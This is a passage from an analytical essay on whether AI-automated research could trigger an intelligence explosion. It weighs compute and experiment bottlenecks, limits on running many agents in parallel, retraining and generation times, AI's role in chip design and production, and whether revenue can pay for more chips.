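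The elasticity matters because it changes the condition for explosive growth. Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of experiments is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress explodes when r is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research input must be above 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If the elasticity is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

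But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If this lets the number of experiments grow as fast as the AI workforce, the condition is again that r is above 1, whatever the elasticity. This holds only if the experiments stay at a fixed level of capability. A company that uses every gain in efficiency to build a stronger model also needs stronger test models, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't rise.

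### The ceiling on speed

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast progress could become with a fixed amount of experiment compute. It uses the same kind of formula as Tadepalli's, with equal weights on compute and labour:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac1\sigma$$

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. An elasticity below 1 makes ρ (rho) negative, so *L* to the power ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, so the pace approaches a ceiling of 2 to the power −1/ρ. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, even with an unlimited number of perfect researchers.

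| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between twofold and 100-fold. After reaching that maximum, progress would slow again if ideas keep getting harder to find and more labour can no longer help.

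Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that experiments are unlikely to prevent an explosion in its early stages, because values in that range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the difference matters sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's at a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times at a ρ of 0.

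Davidson argues, among other things, that the formula was never meant for such large changes. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an AI workforce could grow a millionfold. That is a good reason to distrust the figure of 32 and, equally, a forecast with no ceiling.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because people find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because they would have to test the new methods on the same scarce chips.

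Davidson puts more weight on the ceilings themselves. He considers ceilings below 10 implausible and those below 30 somewhat implausible, having thought through what abundant labour could do in AI research and talked to researchers about it. For example, abundant labour could optimise every piece of code and stop each failing experiment at the first sign of trouble. A washing machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. Better researchers may also help in ways that more researchers do not. The median guess among eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. But these are judgments about a situation nobody has seen, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

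### Smarter and smaller experiments

Researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this saves. The study gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill hardly affected the outcome. Each attempt had one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation.

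A model's score was the compute an expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

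In the ceiling formula, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. At a ρ of −0.2, it would raise the ceiling from 32 to 74. If the doubling continued for another year, the ceiling would rise a further 16-fold and might hardly matter.

But that extrapolation is fragile, because the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have become much quicker at matching what an expert could achieve, but they are moving beyond that level far more slowly.

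The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts were not tested without the rule, so 0.54 could understate the model's performance relative to theirs.

None of the 540 classified official AI submissions contained a newly invented component, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so the test doesn't show that people are better at inventing components. It also doesn't show whether AI can reduce the number of experiments needed when the next advance requires a new idea.

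A more direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments is to let the same model think longer before each one. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It then needed about 28% less experiment compute for the same result, though the confidence interval for this saving includes zero. Extra thinking may therefore replace some experiments, but here it raised the total cost of a run by 53%.

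Thinking can replace an experiment completely only if the researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

The other way to save compute is to run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Forethought points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, because at that elasticity no increase in staff could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker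 evidence against an elasticity of 0.8, because the number of researchers was also growing rapidly.

Small experiments can also miss useful changes. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, certain changes helped mainly in large training runs, and a laboratory that tested only small models could easily have discarded some of them. A laboratory can reduce this risk by testing each idea at several model sizes and projecting the trend, but it still needs occasional large runs to check the projection.

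An elasticity somewhat below 1 or close to it fits this evidence best. The ceiling rises steeply in that range, from 32 at an elasticity of 0.83 to over 1,000 at 0.91. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that a shortage of experiments, compute or data could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming. Davidson tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold, equal to about four years of progress at the recent pace, in less than a year.

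### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of experiments, a company may not be able to divide the work among all its AI researchers. The exponent λ in the growth equation only partly accounts for this, because each doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same percentage. Under the equation, enough researchers could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and the next improvement often depends on the result. A good simulator would let more engineers test ideas at the same time, but someone would have to build it first.

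Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results back together "parallelization technology". At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers can be useful at once, and any beyond that number add nothing. The limit can rise, but raising it is itself a research problem. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly it rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the limit makes no difference, and the usual conditions for an explosion apply.
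- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, though it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

The growth equation gives a sense of how much this could matter. In the earlier case, with an r of 2 and a λ of 0.6, the first doubling of software takes a month and an infinite series of doublings takes 5.3 months in total. That assumes doubling the number of AI researchers also doubles the number of useful ones. If the number of useful researchers rises only 1.68-fold each time the workforce doubles, the total is about 10 months. If it rises 1.41-fold, every doubling takes a month. If it rises by less than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

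In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed inputs therefore still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. Past data cannot be used to estimate the limit, because human research teams probably never grew fast enough to reach it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know and immediately read their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in the number of useful researchers. Coordination also doesn't limit every benefit of automation. AI researchers can become more intelligent, and developers may eventually be able to make them think more differently from each other than people do.

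Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. One suitable problem would be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers could see when added agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The fixed period matters because a group that works for longer also runs out of easy ideas, which could be mistaken for a failure of coordination.

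*Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 agents passed 55%. Up to 128 agents, each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 percentage points, and each doubling beyond that added an average of 1.4. Larger teams were also faster. A team of 128 passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while a team of eight took an hour and a half.

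The gains may have diminished because the last tests were harder to pass, rather than because coordination failed. Reproducing an existing program is also easier to divide than research, because everyone knows from the start what the finished product should do.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tests agents on improving the training of a small language model, a task much closer to Trammell's proposal. Four agents working in parallel did no better on it than one, although parallel work helped on the other three tasks. Progress still levelled off when agents could communicate. On one of the other tasks, a team whose agents communicated and also discarded their accumulated working history finished 15% ahead of the independent agents. Some of the waste therefore seems to come from agents holding on to old approaches, which better tools might fix.

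Other results suggest that tools can raise the limit. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents optimised kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. Teams that shared experience and had specialised roles produced kernels that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those from agents working independently. Coordination can also use few tokens. The coordinating agent in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) used about half a percent of all tokens or less, and its guidance improved the results.

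According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a much larger team, with around ten thousand agents working at once, produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how many of the agents were useful. Human researchers also moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another, which an automated laboratory would have to do itself. In a more controlled test that *Avalon-M1* cites, Anthropic increased teams of Claude Opus 5.5 from one agent to 100 on 24-hour tasks, and scores kept rising, with diminishing returns.

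Extrapolating from such curves to millions of agents would be a mistake. *AIRA_2* (2026), for example, models the performance of AI research agents with a formula in which each further increase in team size or working time helps less. The formula assumes that performance approaches 100% as the number of agents goes to infinity, so it cannot reveal a limit below 100% even if one exists. To find out which of Trammell's cases applies, researchers would need to measure the limit repeatedly as the tools improve.

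### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter turns

Some delays remain no matter how many researchers there are. The calculations in a training run have to happen in order, and a company can't use the next model until the run finishes.

In the growth equations, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In reality, a feedback loop moves in turns, each taking some generation time. Ord illustrates the difference with an AI system whose capability starts at 1 and increases each turn by the square of its current level. If a turn takes three months, capability is 2 after three months, 6 after six months and 42 after nine. In the corresponding continuous equation, it reaches infinity after three months.

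If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, whatever rule sets the size of the improvements, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. In the example, capability passes 3 million after 15 months and 10 trillion after 18.

The loop can reach infinity in finite time only if its total gain eventually exceeds any level and its turns shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If the first turn takes 13 weeks and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 130 weeks. If the second turn instead takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit, and larger improvements per turn cannot make it finite. When infinitely many turns do fit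 into a finite period, adding the same small amount each turn is enough to reach infinity.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects growth towards infinity to stop once they reach a minimum. Suppose generations start at 13 weeks and each is 10% shorter than the last, until they reach a minimum of one week after a little over two years. If each generation of AI is 20% more capable than the last, capability grows about twofold a year at the start and 13,000-fold a year at the minimum. The growth rate then stays constant, but for anyone living through it, this would be practically the same as an explosion.

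Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortens each turn of the feedback loop, then continue at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off as the technology approaches its limits. Even a simple tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year.

The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise in advance. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The doubling time would be falling rapidly, but this could happen with a fixed generation time, so it would not show that growth was heading for infinity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

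### Retraining and slower loops

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether software progress could still accelerate if every improvement required training a new model. At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and one or two years passed between major models.

Davidson argues that software progress could accelerate despite the time needed to retrain models, because companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in about half the time on the same chips. On his central estimate, the pace of software research doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency. One more doubling, used only to make training faster, halves the retraining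 time as well. The full cycle of research and retraining therefore takes about six doublings to become twice as fast, instead of five.

The delay matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of research, two doublings would be needed once retraining is included. The argument also assumes that training time keeps falling in proportion to the computation. If parts of a training run must happen in a fixed order at a fixed speed, training will stop getting shorter, as in Ord's case of a minimum generation time.

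A simulation in the same note finds much longer delays than the argument about five and six doublings implies. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research and compares how long software takes to reach infinity in the equations with and without retraining:

| Software doublings before the pace of research doubles | First doubling of software | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
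|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run takes 100 days and doubles it if the run takes 30. The simulation gives longer delays than the simpler argument because training still takes 100 days when research is already about ten times as fast. The simpler argument assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Retraining is therefore a serious obstacle if full automation arrives suddenly, but less of one if it arrives gradually.

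Companies can also improve AI without retraining it from scratch, by making models cheaper to run, giving them better tools, or changing how several copies work together. Post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, can add new skills in much less time than a new main run takes. Forethought's simulations with retraining leave out these improvements, so they probably overestimate how much retraining delays progress. But the quickest improvements run out soonest. Ord notes that an agent could redesign the software around itself within seconds, but doubts that this would bring much progress while the model stayed the same.

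Slower loops need much larger gains per turn to keep up. The table compares four loops using round figures for how long a turn might take, and shows the gain each turn would have to bring for a twelvefold improvement in two years:

| Change | Illustrative time per turn | Turns in two years | Gain needed per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 4 weeks | 26 | 10% |
| Full retraining | 3 months | 8 | 36% |
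| New chip design | 2 years | 1 | 12-fold |
| New chip factory | 4 years | None | Not possible |

In Ord's examples, the real time for one turn of the feedback loop ranges from seconds for the software around a model to decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. AI could shorten many of these turns, but design is only part of the wait for a new chip or factory. Most of the acceleration in the first years after full automation would therefore have to come from software.

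Waiting time can also be a deliberate choice. Suppose companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a training run takes three months and everything else is instant, the wait would reduce turns of the feedback loop from four a year to between two and two and a half. Even if training became instant, a 60-day wait would allow only about six turns a year.

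By Ord's theorem, a fixed wait would rule out infinite growth through that loop, but growth could still be very fast if each new model were a large improvement. The effect would also depend on what counts as a much stronger model. If a company could make many small improvements without triggering the wait, those improvements would still build on each other.

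## Chip design, chip production and the revenue that pays for them

Hardware improvements take effect more slowly than software improvements, because a factory has to make the new chips and someone has to buy them. AI already helps with chip design, but the later stages also depend on machinery, electricity and money, so faster design alone may add little compute.

### What AI does in chip design

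Chip designers first decide what the chip should do and how its parts will share the work. They then write code that describes the circuits, check it for errors and turn it into a physical layout. Finally, they send the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says the process takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million.

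Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, automates one step of chip layout. It starts from a blank grid and places one component at a time. Google trains it on parts of older chips, rewarding good finished layouts, before using it on a new chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours, while people take weeks or months, and that Google used its layouts in three successive generations of the TPU, the company's own AI chip. On average, these layouts had shorter wires than those by Google's engineers. Shorter wires generally make a chip faster and reduce its power use.

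Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than much older software. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compared it with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones as it runs. On a test design with 532 large components, simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in a fraction of the time and with far fewer computing resources. Google compared AlphaChip with human engineers, so both results can be true. The test design also came from an open-source processor, not from the TPU parts that AlphaChip is trained on. Still, if designers could get equally good layouts from a decades-old method, AlphaChip has added little to hardware progress.

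Newer systems change the circuits themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a coding agent that Google's engineers now use regularly to design TPUs. The agent proposed an unusual circuit that Google built into the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it also found better rules for which data a chip should keep in its fastest memory, a job that had previously taken people months. *AlphaEvolve* gives no figure for how much either result improves a whole chip.

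OpenAI has published such figures for parts of chips. Its models rewrote the circuit code for Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026) reports that this reduced the area of one kind of arithmetic unit by 13% and of another by 10%. OpenAI confirmed the improvements on the manufactured chip. On circuits from AMD's flagship AI processor, the models improved speed, power use and area by up to 14%. Standard engineering software checked that the new circuits behaved exactly like the old ones, and AMD has sent some of the changes to a factory.

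These are real gains on circuits that experts had already optimised heavily, but they are modest for a whole chip. Making a unit 13% smaller lets a designer fit 15% more units into the same space, but if the two kinds of unit fill half of a chip, the whole chip shrinks by only about 6%. The 14% is also the best result rather than the average.

OpenAI described the work with AMD as about a year of progress in less than five months. It presumably meant progress in fine-tuning circuits, because the performance per dollar of AI chips as a whole has improved by about 49% a year. Even a 14% rise in performance per dollar across the whole chip would amount to only four months of progress at that rate.

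It is harder to tell how much AI speeds up chip development. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from design to production, with help from its models. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that this halved the typical development time. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. The usual time is 18 to 36 months, so nine months would be a large improvement and 16 a small one. Some of the speed may also be due to Broadcom, an experienced chip company that worked with OpenAI, and nobody has designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

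OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip produces up to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's leading chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. In their own tests on several leading open models, Shan and colleagues found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They credit the close fit between its hardware and software. The savings of 10–13% in individual units are too small to explain much of the lead.

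The most ambitious system, Verkor's Design Conductor, tries to automate the whole design process by directing a team of AI agents from the first idea to the finished layout. In December 2025 it turned a 219-word description into the design of a simple processor in 12 hours. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) compare the processor's performance to that of an Intel chip from 2011. Designs for similar processors were already public, so the models might have learned from them.

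That explanation hardly works for the second version's main design, an accelerator for a new way of compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory, because Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it. The agents worked for 80 hours, found and fixed an error in one of their own circuits, and fitted the design to a reprogrammable chip. But if manufactured, the accelerator would cover about 6 square millimetres, compared with hundreds for a leading AI chip. The team also had too few computers to test it with a complete language model on more than 64 tokens of text.

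Testing matters more for chips than for software because nobody can fix a manufactured circuit with an update. The masks a factory needs to print one of the most advanced chips cost more than $30 million, and a serious mistake can mean buying new ones. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck in their work. Suppose a design takes 24 months and people spend six of them on review. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only four times as fast.

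AI may eventually take over much of the review too, but the knowledge it needs is hard to collect. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, note that chip researchers often pass on their skills through apprenticeship and do not work at AI companies. They therefore expect AI to automate chip research later than software research. Partnerships could shorten the delay. Synopsys (2026), which makes design software for most of these steps, has signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model they intend to use the software as expert designers do.

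### From a better design to more compute

A more efficient chip lowers the price of compute only for new purchases. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips every year and can now buy chips that are twice as fast for the same price. After one year, half of its chips are new, and it has 50% more compute than it would have had with the old design. After two years, it has 75% more. By then, the chips it bought first may be due for replacement with even better ones.

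Jalapeño chips can run models but not train them, so they directly increase the number of AI researchers a company can run, not the size of its training runs. But if some of the company's older, more flexible chips are still running models, it can move that work to Jalapeño and use the older chips for training.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, which Chan and colleagues give as an example of a feedback loop in an earlier technology. This loop never led to runaway growth because design software made engineers more productive but left much of the work to them, so human labour still limited progress. The loop would become much stronger if AI could do nearly all of that work.

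### Why returns have been high, and why they may fall

Chip research has had an r near 5, much higher than that of software research. According to 80,000 Hours, semiconductor investment rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while a chip's computing power rose a millionfold. These figures imply that computing power doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment, which is about a 27-fold increase. 80,000 Hours incorrectly describes it as a fivefold increase.

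With returns this high, a large AI workforce could greatly speed up chip improvement. An 18-fold increase in research over 40 years is about 7.5% a year. If research had always grown at that rate, all the chip research ever done would equal about 14 years of work at the current level, so today's workforce would need about 14 years to double the total. A workforce ten times as large would need 17 months, and one 100 times as large about seven weeks, if the additional researchers did not duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of the total would bring several doublings of chip performance.

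A 27-fold improvement every seven weeks is unlikely, because much of chip research consists of physical experiments. The historical figure also counts all of companies' research spending, including laboratories and test equipment, so returns to thinking alone must be lower, as Davidson and colleagues point out. With an r of 5 and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and equipment, progress could still accelerate if labour made up more than 20% of research input. With a lower elasticity, a shortage of equipment would eventually stop the acceleration.

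80,000 Hours attributes the millionfold gain to both innovation and economies of scale. Manufacturers spread their fixed costs over more chips and learned from experience as production grew. Adding designers alone could not have produced these improvements.

Rising factory costs make transistors per dollar grow more slowly than transistor density. If a new process fits twice as many transistors on a silicon wafer but each wafer costs 50% more, a dollar buys only a third more transistors. If that happened with every generation, an r of 5 for density would correspond to an r of about 2 for transistors per dollar. That would still be well above 1, but it would leave less margin to absorb the cost of experiments.

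The physical limits are also closer than they were in 1971. Parts of a modern transistor are only a few atoms thick, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them as they used to. AI chips have continued to improve partly because they calculate with less precise numbers. Each halving of precision, from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4, can roughly double a chip's speed, but few halvings are left.

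Other improvements, such as specialised circuits, faster memory and new materials, may have further to go. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could still improve about a millionfold before it reached effective physical limits. At an improvement rate of 49% a year, that would take 35 years. If r stayed at 5, it would take only 16 times as much research as people have done so far. But r has to fall as a technology approaches its limits, so the last part of the millionfold gain would take much more research than the first. An r between 1 and 5 seems the most reasonable assumption for the next few years of chip research. There is more doubt about labour's part in that research than about whether better chips are possible.

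### Building more chips

A company can also get more compute by buying more chips of the same design. Davidson and colleagues describe a chip production loop that begins when AI and robots take over the work of making chips. In the complete version, robots mine the materials, make the equipment, build the factories and run them. More chips then support more and better AI, which designs better robots.

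AI can help with parts of chip production long before robots can do all of it. The startup Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, several times faster. Faster simulations help engineers prepare a manufacturing process, but they do not speed up the delivery of machines or the construction of factories.

How long extra compute takes to arrive depends on what has to change. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an existing factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but that producing as many chips as are already in use would take about 12 months. They base the second estimate on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling every year. A new factory takes years. If a new design also depends on better lithography machines, the manufacturer must first build and install them.

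Better designs can partly make up for a shortage of factories. A chip that needs 10% less silicon for the same performance lets a factory produce about 11% more compute from the same number of wafers. AI can therefore increase the supply of compute by improving chip designs, even before it can build anything.

Memory is one current shortage, as Krishna and colleagues reported in May 2026. Their accelerator uses Google's TurboQuant, an algorithm that compresses the intermediate results a language model stores by a factor of 4.3. It does not compress the model's parameters, so the total memory saving is smaller. But for agents with long contexts, whose stored results take up much of the memory, a better algorithm may provide more working capacity than a memory factory could in the same year.

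Electricity can also be scarce, and if a data centre cannot get a larger power connection, output per kilowatt matters more than output per dollar. OpenAI plans to install gigawatts of Jalapeño chips. At 700 watts each, one gigawatt could power at most 1.4 million chips, and fewer after accounting for cooling and other equipment. If the chips produce 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt, OpenAI's best figure, the same connection could support nearly twice as many AI researchers. To run more than that, the company would need better chips, better software or another power station.

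Processors, memory and electricity cannot easily replace each other, so each time one shortage eases, another limits growth. A data centre with twice as many processors but no more memory or electricity gets much less than twice as much done. Automating chip factories would therefore achieve little if the builders of power stations and memory factories still worked at their old speed.

If robots could do every step, twice as many robots, with twice as many tools and factories, could produce about twice as many robots and chips. The stock of both could then grow exponentially without any new inventions. If the robots also improved their own technology, growth would accelerate. Scarce raw materials tend to slow growth, although Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has historically more than made up for this scarcity.

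That growth might be slower than it sounds. 80,000 Hours cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, which doubles it in just over two and a half years. The world's AI chip capacity has recently grown much faster, about 2.5-fold a year, because chips are improving and AI companies are taking factory space, engineers and capital away from other uses. Once AI has most of the available factory space, AI chip capacity can grow faster than the factories only through better technology.

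### How the slower loops could sustain acceleration

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. In the narrowest, AI improves only software. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI also improves chip technology, and in a "full-stack" explosion, AI and robots produce the chips as well. They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production.

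| Loop | Main delay | Chance it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Further growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce enough new chips | 65% | 75% | 1 million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

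In this scheme, progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate it alone. Better chips and more factories allow more AI systems to work on software research, which can make up for ideas getting harder to find. A larger stock of chips may also make new kinds of software worthwhile, as larger training runs have done before.

The growth equation shows how fast the stock of chips must grow to keep software progress from slowing. In the earlier case, where r for software is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11% longer than the one before if the stock of chips is fixed. If the stock grows by 19% during each doubling, the larger AI workforce exactly cancels the slowdown. At the recent chip growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, software would keep doubling about every two and a quarter months, without accelerating. Progress would speed up only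 if chip growth itself sped up, which AI could cause by improving chip technology or production.

This supports the claim but also shows that such an acceleration might be slow. In the example, each new chip affects software immediately, while AI's improvements to chips take many months to reach data centres and its improvements to factories take years. Progress might slow after the easiest software gains and pick up again only when the new hardware arrived. Davidson and colleagues consider a similar path and think it has received too little attention. But if software had already advanced a long way, the better AI might shorten the later delays, and the slower loops would start at a much higher speed.

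The percentages are best read as informed judgments from early 2025. They leave out regulation and conflict, which matter most for the loop with the highest percentage. An AI company can change its own software without asking anyone, while a new factory needs land, permits, electricity and suppliers in several countries. The 90% for all the loops together therefore describes what would be technically possible without regulation or conflict. The 75% for software and chip technology seems more relevant to the next decade, although it depends on how much of chip research is thinking rather than experiment.

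### Who pays for the chips

The revenue loop depends on how much AI can earn, because chip design and production have to be paid for. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour and does the work of an office employee. It could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, so companies would have a very strong reason to buy more.

Most of the recent growth in compute has come from higher spending. If spending had stayed level, better chips would have let companies buy 49% more compute each year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that is only a third of the 3.3-fold annual growth in total capacity since 2022, and a little under half of the more recent 2.5-fold growth. Sustaining this pace therefore depends on whether AI can earn enough for spending to keep rising.

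According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. At the middle of both ranges, 10% more compute goes with about 12% more revenue. If more compute caused all of the revenue growth, spending more on chips would raise revenue more than proportionally, and the loop could speed up.

But better software also raised revenue over those years. If the efficiency of running models improved 2.5-fold a year, effective compute for running them grew almost ninefold, while revenue grew only fourfold to fivefold, so 10% more effective compute goes with about 7% more revenue. Doubling the stock of chips without improving the software would then raise revenue by about 60%, which would not pay for the next doubling at the same prices. The loop would depend on both software and chips continuing to improve.

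Neither figure measures cause and effect, because customers were also discovering what AI could do for them and companies were opening new markets. Revenue also depends on price. If a company doubles the amount of AI work it sells but competition lowers the price by 40%, its revenue rises by only 20%. Cunningham and colleagues leave it to future research to estimate whether economic feedback loops could sustain acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a loop in its growth model, where higher output pays for more research.

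The companies' compute spending gives some idea of how much revenue they would need to cover their costs. Serving customers took about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so customers would have had to pay 2.5 times the cost of serving them to cover all of it. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took less than a third, so they would have had to pay more than three times that cost. These figures exclude salaries and the company's other expenses.

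As this multiple rose, Anthropic needed larger profit margins or more money from investors. The same is true of any company that increases research faster than sales. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and it has to find other funding for whatever its revenue doesn't cover. 80,000 Hours notes that the leading AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars.

Outside money can speed up the loop considerably. Suppose a company's revenue covers half of its spending and investors pay for the rest. If revenue grows 4.5-fold a year and spending fourfold, revenue covers 56% of spending after one year and 63% after two, but the amount the company needs from investors still rises steeply. If revenue only doubles while spending grows fourfold, revenue covers 25% after one year. Investors would then have to provide six times as much as before, or the company would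 have to buy fewer chips.

Chipmakers can also help finance their customers. Gonzales (2025) reports in *OpenAI Inks Chip Deal With AMD* that OpenAI agreed to buy AMD's processors over several years and received an option to buy up to 10% of AMD. If the deal raises AMD's share price, the option becomes more valuable, and OpenAI could use some of that value to pay for chips. In effect, AMD's shareholders would bear part of the cost in exchange for higher sales. The arrangement works well while investors expect AI to grow, but if their expectations fell, the option would lose value just as other funding became harder to get.

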